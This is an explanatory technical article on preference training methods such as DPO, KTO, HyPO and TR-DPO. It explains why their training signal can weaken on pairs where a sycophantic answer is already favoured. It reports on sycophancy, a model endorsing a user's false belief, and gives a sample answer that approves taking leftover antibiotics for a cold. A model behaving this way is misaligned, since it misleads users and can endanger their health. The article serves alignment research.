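# Vanishing gradients in preference optimisation when a harmful answer already scores as well as an accurate one

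## How preference training turns a pair of answers into a gradient

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons between answers. A developer collects prompts with two answers each, and a human rater or another model judges which answer is better. Training then shifts the model's probabilities towards the better answer and away from the worse one. Each item in the dataset is called a preference pair and consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l.

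Preference training is part of post-training, which is everything that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the best-known way to train directly on preference pairs. According to Lambert's chapter on DPO, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B were all trained with it or a variant of it.

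DPO, like nearly all neural network training, uses gradients. A loss function assigns each pair of answers a number that falls as the model does better on that pair. The gradient of the loss is the direction of parameter change that would raise this number fastest, so training takes a small step in the opposite direction. A pair whose gradient is close to zero barely changes the model.

That becomes a safety problem when developers use preference pairs to correct a harmful habit, such as agreeing with users' mistakes, and the harmful answer already scores as high as the accurate one. In plain DPO, a pair whose answers score equally under the method's own reward still receives half of the largest weight the loss can give. Researchers sometimes describe the gradient as vanishing in this situation, which is true under some methods and for some meanings of "scores".

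### A false belief and two answers

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks how many days to take leftover amoxicillin. Answer A explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, and advises the user not to take the tablets. Answer B agrees with the user and recommends five days. A developer who wants the model to correct such beliefs would label A as chosen and B as rejected in the dataset.

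Answer B is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even though it is false or unsound. To measure sycophancy, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take prompts that convey a false belief, sample the model's answers, score each answer from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses the belief, and average the scores. Errors that the model would make without any cue from the user do not count, because those are failures of competence. Some researchers also use the word for flattery or emotional validation that contains no factual error.

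Sycophancy is the main test case here because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, it often increases after preference-based post-training, the stage that is supposed to reduce misalignment. They add that it also tends to rise with model size. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the increase in OLMo 3, a family of open models, to the DPO stage. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone reproduced less than half of the increase, while each of six contrastive methods, which learn from a good and a bad example together, matched or exceeded it. Something in the contrast between the two answers therefore contributes to the increase, in addition to the content of the chosen ones. Sycophancy on factual questions is also practical to study because there is a right answer, so researchers can distinguish pairs that train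 the wrong behaviour from pairs that merely reflect taste.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is tiny for an answer of ordinary length. Practitioners therefore use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose a model gives answer A a log-probability of −42 and answer B one of −38. A's log-probability minus B's, −4, is the model's margin on the pair. The model is therefore about 55 (e⁴) times as likely to produce exactly B as exactly A.

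Nothing in those numbers reflects what people want. To get from comparisons to a score, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which every answer has a hidden reward r and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The model assumes that only the difference between rewards matters, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability. It also assumes that preferences are transitive, so that someone who ranks A over B and B over C will probably rank A over C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences violate both assumptions.

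In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the next step is to train a reward model, a separate network that estimates r. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the learned reward. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the preference pairs. If raters reliably prefer A to B on pairs like the antibiotics one, and the network learns which features led to that preference, it gives A a higher learned reward than B.

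Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the model in training, to produce answers with high learned reward. Left alone this would drive the policy into strange text on which the reward model's estimates are worthless, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage:

maximise: mean reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

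The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy produces, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π stands for the policy's probability and π_ref for the reference model's. Beta sets the strength of the tie: a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter for the inverse, so in their formulas a large β means a weak tie.)

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives in small steps. Write the KL term out as an average and divide the whole expression by −β. The task is now to minimise the average of log(π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))). The denominator is the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Dividing it by its sum over all possible answers, Z(x), makes it a proper probability distribution, and the expression becomes a KL divergence between the policy and that distribution,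 plus a term the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and subtracting B's line from A's gives a version in terms of margins, which explains a good deal of what follows:

policy margin = reference margin + (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β

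With a reference margin of −4, a reward difference of 1 in A's favour and β = 0.1, the best policy has a margin of +6 and almost always produces A rather than B. At β = 0.5, the same reward difference raises the margin only to −2. B remains the likelier answer even though the reward model ranks the two correctly, because the penalty for moving further from the reference model would outweigh the gain in reward.

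### What DPO puts in the reward model's place

The sum Z(x) runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this by reading the solution backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then a policy determines the reward for which it would be best:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so the Z(x) term, which is the same for both answers, cancels. The remaining term for each answer, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), is its implicit reward. It is positive if the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if lower. Training therefore requires neither a separate reward network nor a reinforcement-learning loop.

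Putting implicit rewards into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(z), with z = β × (policy margin − reference margin)

The bracket is the relative margin, which is the policy's margin minus the reference model's, and the loss depends on nothing else. Whether the policy's margin on a pair is −4 or +400, it affects the loss only through this difference. Lambert's implementation shows this in four lines of code, which compute the policy margin, compute the reference margin, subtract the second from the first, and apply β and the log-sigmoid.

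### The gradient, step by step

The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ′(z)/σ(z). The derivative of the sigmoid is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so this simplifies to −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z).

Next comes the effect of the model's parameters on z. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and drop out. What is left is β times the gradient of the policy's log-probability for the chosen answer minus the gradient of its log-probability for the rejected one. Multiplying the two results gives

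gradient = −β σ(−z) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

The bracket determines the direction of the update. Because training steps against the gradient, the update raises the log-probability of A relative to that of B. The factor in front of the bracket, β σ(−z), is the gradient weight, a single number that sets how strongly this pair affects the parameters compared with other pairs. It can approach β but never exceed it.

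| z | Relative margin if β = 0.1 | Gradient weight, as a fraction of β | State of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 0.88 | Closer to B than the reference model is |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Same margin as the reference model |
| 2 | 20 | 0.12 | Closer to A than the reference model is |
| 5 | 50 | 0.007 | Much closer to A; the loss is nearly flat |

The bottom row shows saturation, the state in which a loss is so flat that its gradient weight is close to zero. A pair at z = 0 has about four times the weight of a pair at z = 2 and about 75 times the weight of a pair at z = 5. With a larger β, saturation occurs at a smaller relative margin. The weight falls to 0.007 of its maximum at a margin of 50 when β = 0.1, and at a margin of 5 when β = 1.

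The size of the gradient depends on both the weight and the difference in the bracket. If A and B are almost the same text, the two gradients in the bracket are almost the same too, so their difference may be tiny whatever the weight. The gradient can also grow while the weight falls. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, logged the length of the whole gradient in a DPO run and found that it averaged about 30 in the first 83 steps and about 90 afterwards, although the loss had become flatter by then. A low weight means that a pair contributes a smaller gradient than it would at z = 0 with the same difference in the bracket, but not necessarily that the model has stopped changing.

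### Every pair starts at half weight

At the first step of DPO, the policy is normally a copy of the reference model. Its margin on each pair equals the reference margin, so z is 0 and the gradient weight is β/2, however strongly the model favours B. Both margins are −4 for the antibiotics pair, but the weight would be the same if both were −400. If the developer chooses a reference other than the starting model, the two margins can differ from the start.

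In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified, linear version of DPO that starts at the reference model. The same factor, β/2, multiplies the initial update there, whatever rejected answers the dataset contains. Qu and colleagues tracked the product σ(z)σ(−z), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0. It averaged 0.24993 over those first 83 steps, which corresponds to a z within about 0.03 of zero and a weight between 0.49 and 0.51 of the maximum. Over the rest of the run, the average for plain DPO fell to 0.23724, which fits a weight of roughly 0.39. Individual pairs may have moved much further than these averages, but the averages rule out a general collapse of the weight at the start.

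Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, wrongly state that DPO's gradient is small when the reference model gives the rejected answer a sufficiently higher probability than the chosen one. Their gradient formula has the same weight as the one above, σ(−z), which is 0.5 whenever the policy's margin equals the reference model's, however negative that margin is. The mistake seems to come from treating a low probability for A as a high relative margin. Yang and colleagues are right that the weight declines later, as the policy's margin rises above the reference model's, and that it can become small while B is still the more likely answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". It is a real defect, but it develops only during training.

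The weight rises when the implicit reward ranks the answers in the wrong order. Suppose updates on other pairs have made the policy more agreeable, and its margin on the antibiotics pair has fallen from −4 to −24. At β = 0.1, this drop of 20 makes z equal to −2, and the pair's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.88 of the maximum. Rafailov and colleagues designed the loss to behave this way, and report that a naive version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

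But the extra pull helps only if the label is right. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) observe in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that mislabelled pairs tend to fall in this region of strong updates. If a rater had marked B as the better answer, a policy that had moved towards the correction would have a negative z on that pair, and DPO would push it back towards agreement with more than half of the maximum weight. For a developer worried about sycophancy, this is arguably worse than a vanishing gradient.

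### Four meanings of "scores as well"

Much of the confusion goes away once it is clear which score is equal.

The policy may give A and B equal probability, so that its margin is zero. In plain DPO, the training signal is then lost only if the reference model favoured B so strongly that bringing the margin to zero has already made z large. At β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.40 of its maximum if the reference margin was −4, but 0.007 if it was −50.

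If A and B instead have equal implicit reward, then z = 0 and DPO keeps half of its maximum weight. But some other losses, including KTO, can give almost no weight to a bad answer with a high implicit reward. According to Raheja and Pochhi, KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

With a separate reward model, the signal for this pair disappears when A and B have equal learned reward, because the best policy under the RLHF objective then leaves the reference model's margin between them unchanged. Shapira and colleagues show that if the learned reward is higher on average for agreement, the policy moves towards B.

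Finally, the raters may split evenly, with half marking A as better and half marking B. Each of their pairs starts DPO with half the maximum weight, but the gradients from the two groups are equal and opposite, so they sum to zero.

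## Why DPO stops early when the starting model favours the harmful answer

On a pessimistic pair, the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. The antibiotics pair is an example, with a reference margin of −4 nats. (A nat is a unit of natural logarithm, and each nat multiplies the ratio between two probabilities by about 2.7.) Like any other pair, a pessimistic pair starts DPO at half weight, and the problem arises once the policy has begun to improve.

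Yuan and colleagues give an example with β = 1 and a reference margin of −3. If training raises the policy margin to −1, the relative margin is 2 and the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.119 of its maximum. Yet the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to produce the rejected answer as the chosen one. They call this premature satisfaction, because on a pessimistic pair the policy can move a long way from the reference model and still rank the answers wrongly.

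How much this matters depends on β. In their DPO runs, Yuan and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the margins in the example give a weight of 0.45, so almost no signal is lost. The weight falls close to zero only if the reference model is wrong by tens of nats at β = 0.1, or by hundreds at β = 0.01, but errors that large do occur on long answers.

Yang and colleagues describe the same defect geometrically. As β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, reference margin − policy margin), which is zero as soon as the policy's margin exceeds the reference model's. In this limit, the target margin for the antibiotics pair would in effect be −4. They argue that policies can become trapped between the reference margin and zero, where the loss is falling but the ranking is still wrong. "Trapped" is too strong for any finite β, because the pair's gradient never reaches zero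 and always favours A over B. The important question is therefore how long the policy takes to correct the ranking.

### How far the loss has to fall

A theorem by Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, gives the exact point at which the ranking becomes right. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

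DPO loss on the pair ≤ −log σ(βc)

The reference margin is −c, so the loss equals −log σ(β × (policy margin + c)). The ranking is right when the policy margin is at least zero, and setting that margin to zero gives the threshold, −log σ(βc).

Every pair starts at a loss of −log σ(0), or 0.693. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.127 if the reference model favours the harmful answer by 20 nats, and 0.007 if it favours it by 50 nats. The gradient weight equals 1 − e^(−loss), so it shrinks as the loss does and nearly equals the loss when the loss is small.

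This also allows a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose each update moves the policy's margin in proportion to the gradient weight, and nothing else changes. The number of updates needed to reach a margin of zero is then proportional to βc + e^(βc) − 1. If the weight had stayed at one half, the number would be proportional to 2βc. The last column of the table shows the first quantity divided by the second.

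| Reference model favours the rejected answer by | Loss at which the ranking becomes right (β = 0.1) | Gradient weight there, as a fraction of β | Updates needed, relative to a constant half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 0.513 | 0.40 | 1.1 times |
| 20 nats | 0.127 | 0.12 | 2.1 times |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 0.007 | 15 times |
| 100 nats | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 1,100 times |

Stopping early is therefore a nuisance when the starting model favours the harmful answer by 20 nats, and close to prohibitive at 100 nats. It hardly matters for the antibiotics pair, where the gap is 4 nats.

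### Few rankings flip in practice

Chen and colleagues also measured how often DPO corrects a wrong ranking. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworker comparisons. They tracked 1,000 of the training pairs, recording whether the reference model and the policy ranked each one correctly. At the lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs. The loss had fallen mainly because margins grew on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

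The 10% figure comes from one Pythia run, but Chen and colleagues report that the main results held for the other models and seeds. These results are from 2024 and cover a single dataset and models that are small and old by current standards. Still, when Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs, the model ranked only 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly.

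It is less clear that saturation explains the low flip rate. Chen and colleagues print three of the hardest pairs, on which the reference model favoured the rejected answer by 419 to 458 nats. In the most extreme pair, a user asks about VPN services, the chosen answer is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected answer is "You're welcome." Length accounts for most of a gap like that. A correction with an explanation is also usually longer than "yes, five days", so in a pair about a false belief, the reference model can favour the rejected answer just because it is shorter.

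At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the average loss on the VPN pair had risen from 0.693 to 3.05, which corresponds to a gradient weight of about 0.95. The policy had moved towards the rejected answer, so DPO was weighting this pair's gradient almost as heavily as it can. Presumably the updates from other pairs outweighed this pair's. The experiment is good evidence that DPO rarely repaired rankings in these runs, but weaker evidence that a vanishing weight was the reason.

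### Slow training and a wrong optimum

So far the policy has been heading for the right ranking too slowly. It can also be heading for the wrong one. Chen and colleagues derive the policy that perfect optimisation would produce if the data reflected the true share of raters, α, who prefer the accurate answer:

optimal policy margin = reference margin + log(α / (1 − α)) / β

If 60% of raters prefer the accurate answer, the DPO optimum shifts the log-odds towards it by log(0.6/0.4)/β, or about 4.05 nats at β = 0.1. If the reference model favours the harmful answer by more than that, the optimal model still favours it, and extra training does not help. The antibiotics pair, at 4 nats, would end up almost exactly even. The limit rises to about 11 nats when 75% of raters prefer the accurate answer and 22 nats when 90% do. Lowering β to 0.01 raises it tenfold.

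Yang and colleagues derive the same condition from rewards and conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when the condition fails. Chen and colleagues' derivation contradicts this, because it gives both methods the same optimum whatever the reference margin. However, this shared optimum does not always rank the preferred answer first.

Most preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which does not mean that all raters would agree. For a single pair with one label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no finite optimum. The 4.05-nat limit appears when labels conflict, either because several raters disagreed about the same pair or because many similar pairs were labelled differently.

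To find out whether incomplete training or a wrong optimum causes more of the error, Chen and colleagues compared real models with the ideal on a small dataset in which four people had judged each pair. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model, ranked 42% of the pairs correctly, while the estimated ideal was 99% at the median of the β values they tried. Four models fell short of the ideal by 19 to 59 percentage points. If these estimates are right, incomplete training causes far more of the error than a wrong optimum does. However, the calculation treats four unanimous votes as near-certain agreement in the whole population, so it probably overestimates the ideal. A wrong optimum could also cause much more of the error on questions where raters are more evenly split.

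More updates or a higher learning rate can help when training is slow, but correcting a wrong optimum requires changing β, the reference model, the labels or the loss itself.

### Clipping the reference margin

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, changes one term of the loss. If the reference margin is negative, HyPO replaces it with zero:

z = β × (policy margin − max(0, reference margin))

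HyPO changes nothing on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. On pessimistic pairs, it makes the weight depend on the policy's own margin, so the weight is still one half when the policy begins to rank the pair correctly. In the example with β = 1, HyPO raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.73. For a pair that the reference model gets wrong by 50 nats at β = 0.1, HyPO needs about a twenty-fifth as many updates as DPO, according to the rough estimate used for the table.

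Clipping also moves the optimum, though sometimes not far enough to rank the majority's choice first. Suppose 60% of raters choose A, 40% choose B, and the dataset contains both kinds of label. HyPO clips the reference margin on the pairs that favour A but leaves it unchanged on the pairs that favour B, because there the reference model agrees with the label. At β = 0.1, the gradients from the two kinds of pair balance at an optimum that ranks A first as long as the reference model favours B by less than about 11 nats, compared with 4.05 for DPO. Once more than two-thirds of raters choose A, HyPO's optimum ranks A first however strongly the reference model favours B.

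Yuan and colleagues tested HyPO on base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using the AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard benchmarks. In both, a GPT-4 model judges whether an answer is better than a baseline model's. HyPO's average relative improvement was 41.2% over DPO and 15.1% over SimPO, which doesn't use a reference model. Relative improvements can look large when scores are low. On Arena-Hard, the base version of Mistral rose from 7.9% to 13.9%, which is six percentage points but a relative gain of 76%.

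The 41.2% result also reflects two changes besides clipping. The main version of HyPO uses a stronger reference model, already trained with SimPO, and requires an extra margin of 10 nats on every pair. With clipping alone, at β = 0.01, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 24.3% to 28.8%, compared with 34.7% for the full method. The share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 55.9% to 60.4%. A simpler alternative, DPO plus some supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, reached 26.1% and 56.3% on the same two measures. Clipping therefore helps by itself, but accounts for less than half of the full method's win-rate gain in that setting.

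Yang and colleagues arrived at a similar idea. They add a margin to DPO's loss that depends on the reference model's probabilities, and report a rise from 28.9% to 32.6% on Arena-Hard and from 25.1% to 26.6% on AlpacaEval. They also derive a second version that requires the policy to prefer the chosen answer by a set amount. The loss for this version is algebraically the same as the smoothed form of HyPO, which replaces the sharp corner at zero with a gradual bend.

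Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, keeps DPO's loss and adds a penalty while the policy ranks the rejected answer higher. The penalty lowers the probability of the reference model's own default answer to the prompt and grows with the size of the ranking error. On Llama-3-8B, the method reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 46.4%, compared with 41.8% for DPO. The penalty has the right target if the default answer to the antibiotics prompt is to agree, but it suppresses good behaviour if the default is a short, sound correction and the pair is pessimistic only because the chosen answer is longer. Sun leaves open how to tell harmful defaults from acceptable ones.

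HyPO has a similar weakness, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other answer, the pair counts as pessimistic, and HyPO pushes harder towards the wrong answer than DPO would. Suppose a model tends to correct users and a rater marks an agreeable answer as better. DPO's weight on that pair would decline as the policy moved towards agreement, which would limit the damage, but HyPO removes this protection. Developers who use HyPO against sycophancy therefore need more confidence in their labels than they would with DPO.

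### Training without a reference model

Another option is to drop the reference model altogether. The best-known method of this kind is SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets out, SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer to win by a target margin γ:

loss = −log σ(β × (average log-probability of y_w − average log-probability of y_l) − γ)

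When the two answers score equally, the gradient weight is σ(γ), which is above one half for any positive γ and is 0.73 when γ = 1. Premature satisfaction in the original sense cannot occur because the loss contains no reference margin.

But the average per token can rank answers differently from the whole-answer probability. Suppose that the correction in the antibiotics pair has 42 tokens and a log-probability of −42, while the agreeable answer has 19 tokens and a log-probability of −38. The averages are −1 and −2, so SimPO's measure already puts the correction ahead, even though the model is more likely to produce the exact text of the agreeable answer. SimPO's score matches only the ranking by average log-probability, although *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* presents it as matching the ranking that applies when the model generates text. Chen and colleagues point out that it is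 unclear how one would sample from length-normalised probabilities. However, averaging keeps SimPO from treating a pair as hard merely because the better answer is longer.

SimPO usually beats DPO on the standard benchmarks. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the base version of Llama-3-8B scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval with SimPO and 24.3% with DPO, and the instruction-tuned version scored 46.0% with SimPO and 40.9% with DPO. But unlike DPO, SimPO does not explicitly tie the trained model to the starting model.

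### Stronger and updated references

A developer can keep DPO's loss and replace the reference model with one that makes fewer ranking errors. Suppose the policy starts with a margin of −4 on the antibiotics pair and the new reference model has a margin of +5. At β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.71 instead of 0.5, and it is still above 0.5 when the policy begins to rank the pair correctly.

Such references are hard to find for every pair. Yuan and colleagues measured the margins of three versions of Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback training set: the raw model, a fine-tuned one and one they had further trained with SimPO. The stronger models favoured the rejected answer less often, but even the SimPO-trained model did so on about 45% of pairs. These margins are not adjusted for length, so the model probably favoured some of the rejected answers only because the chosen ones were longer.

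The reference model can also be updated during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) proposes two ways to do this, under the name TR-DPO. A soft update blends some of the policy's parameters into the reference model at every step. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model at fixed intervals, which resets the relative margin to zero and every pair's weight to one half. If the model initially favours the harmful answer by 50 nats, training could then reverse that preference in three stages of 20 nats each. At β = 0.1, the pair's weight would never drop below about 0.12, whereas with a fixed reference model it would fall to 0.007 by the time the preference reversed.

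*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) likewise argues that, in models that handle images, a fixed reference model causes saturation late in training when it gives the preferred answer a very low probability.

Updating the reference model also changes where training ends up. If 60% of raters prefer the accurate answer and β = 0.1, the optimum lies 4.05 nats above the reference margin. If training reached that optimum before each hard update, five rounds would add about 20 nats, enough to overcome a sizeable bias in the starting model. The same arithmetic applies if 60% of raters prefer the harmful answer, so repeated updates can turn a slim majority for agreement into a strong tendency to agree.

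Gorbatovski and colleagues designed TR-DPO to reduce overoptimisation, the decline in quality as a policy drifts far from its reference. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. On Arena-Hard, it rose from 15.9% to 21.3% and 20.2%, respectively. The instruction-tuned model gained less, and hard updates did not improve its Arena-Hard result. Yuan and colleagues also found that TR-DPO outperformed DPO in all four of their settings, though it did worse than HyPO.

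TR-DPO's update schedule needs tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues used hard updates every 512 steps for the Pythia models and every 32 steps for Llama. Soft updates that worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia did worse than plain DPO on the 6.9-billion-parameter one. TR-DPO also lets the policy move further from the original model, because each update moves the reference towards the current policy.

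### What the reference model protects

All of these remedies loosen the tie to the starting model, at least on some pairs. The main argument for keeping that tie is that the starting model's general abilities come from earlier training, and a few thousand preference pairs contain very little information about them. A policy can learn to separate chosen from rejected answers in the dataset and still become worse at writing new ones.

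Chen and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia 2.8B. They tracked ranking accuracy and win rate, the share of the trained model's answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred to the reference model's. Both rose early in DPO training, while the policy was still close to the reference model. As the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy kept improving but win rate declined. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this split, because the loss on held-out pairs was still falling. In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference margin in the loss by factors from 0 to 2 and found that the two measures moved together when the reference model's influence was strong. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the model's ability to generate text.

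Even when a model ranks the two answers correctly, it may produce something else, because nearly all of its probability lies on other texts. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers in the dataset and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended. It also raised the probability of the model's original most likely answer, which was not among the preferred ones.

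Gorbatovski and colleagues dispute that moving far from the starting model is harmful in itself. When they compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model, GPT-4 gave higher quality scores to those trained with updated references. The quality of these policies also held up at distances where plain DPO's had begun to fall. Lowering β in plain DPO did not have the same effect. The disagreement with Chen and colleagues is partly about method, since different training methods can move a policy the same distance. Both sets of experiments used Pythia 2.8B, so neither settles the question for larger models.

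In Yuan and colleagues' tests of general ability, HyPO had the highest average over six tests in three of four settings, but it did modestly worse than DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 49.7% against DPO's 54.7% on the base version of Llama-3-8B, and 70.3% against DPO's 73.5% on the instruction-tuned version. These losses do not cancel HyPO's gains elsewhere, but they are a reason to check each ability separately instead of relying on the average.

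### Tests of sycophancy

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure which answers a judge model prefers, not sycophancy. Of Yuan and colleagues' other tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring sycophancy, because it checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. HyPO beat DPO on it in three of four settings, by 2.8 to 4.9 percentage points. But TruthfulQA does not test whether a model gives in to a user who believes the falsehood, so none of these results shows that HyPO, TR-DPO or the methods of Yang and Sun reduce sycophancy.

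*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often models abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. SimPO and ORPO, which work without a reference model, were among the methods that matched or exceeded DPO's sycophancy. This is discouraging evidence about SimPO, but the training pairs contained no open sycophancy. The result therefore concerns how models pick up the habit, and does not test whether SimPO could correct it on pairs that contrast agreement with accuracy.

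*TD-DPO* (2026) compares several methods on a sycophancy benchmark for conversations about autism intervention. Its own method, which focuses on the differences between the two answers, performed best on all three base models. The paper suggests that SimPO did worse because it mainly adjusts for length and does not directly target sycophancy.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a baseline that uses DPO to train Qwen3-8B on pairs of answers that a judge model had labelled by whether they endorsed the user's actions. Training improved the objective, but on one of two datasets the model's rate of endorsement still missed the target. The training metric was the share of pairs on which the chosen answer had the higher implicit reward. On a pessimistic pair, that can be true while the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.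 Either premature satisfaction or a failure to generalise to new prompts could explain the result. Developers could begin to separate the two explanations by also recording the share of training pairs on which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

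## Loss functions that ignore a bad answer with a high implied reward

DPO's weight on a pair falls as the policy moves towards the chosen answer and rises as it moves towards the rejected one, whereas KTO's weight falls in both directions. Once training has made a harmful answer much more likely than it was under the reference model, the answer's implied reward is so high that KTO's gradient almost vanishes, and training does little to make the answer less likely again.

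### How KTO scores a single answer

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People value an outcome relative to a reference point, and a further gain or loss matters less the further they already are from that point. Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) applies the same kind of curve to a language model's answers.

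Each training example consists of a prompt, one answer and a label, either desirable or undesirable. A thumbs-down on answer B in the antibiotics example would be enough, and a developer who already has preference pairs can split each pair into two examples. For each answer, KTO uses r, the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. This is the implicit reward without the factor β. The value of the answer is then

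desirable answer: v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀))

undesirable answer: v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r))

and the loss is λ_D or λ_U minus this value. Training therefore raises r above z₀ for desirable answers and lowers it below z₀ for undesirable ones.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of r over the policy's own answers. It discourages the policy from raising r for a good answer by raising r for everything it writes, because z₀ then rises as well and the value does not change. Sampling new answers at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched examples, and replace a negative average with zero. They treat z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient.

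The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that λ_D times the number of desirable examples should be 1 to 1.5 times the corresponding product for undesirable ones. With ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, λ_D would be between 10 and 15 if λ_U is 1. They add that giving the undesirable examples more total weight may work better where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxicity. Sycophancy is arguably a similar case.

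### The weight on an undesirable answer

For an undesirable answer, let u = β(z₀ − r). A negative u means that the policy has moved towards the bad answer. The loss is λ_U(1 − σ(u)), and its derivative with respect to u is −λ_U σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). Since z₀ counts as a constant, u falls by β whenever r rises by 1, which gives

gradient = λ_U β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) × ∇ log π(y|x)

Each training step moves against this gradient, which lowers the answer's probability. With λ_U = 1, the weight peaks at 0.25β when u = 0 and falls to 0.105β at u = −2 and about 0.007β at u = −5. DPO's weight is still about 0.99β when its own z is −5.

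The difference comes from the shape of the two losses. DPO's loss, −log σ(z), keeps rising in an almost straight line as the ranking gets worse, so its slope stays close to its maximum. KTO's loss cannot exceed λ_U, so it has to level off, and its slope approaches zero.

Proposition 4.1 in *KTO* states that the KTO update tends to zero as the reward implied by the current policy tends to plus or minus infinity. The proof in the revised version adds the condition that the gradient of the answer's log-probability stays bounded. Without it, a growing gradient could offset the shrinking weight that multiplies it in the update.

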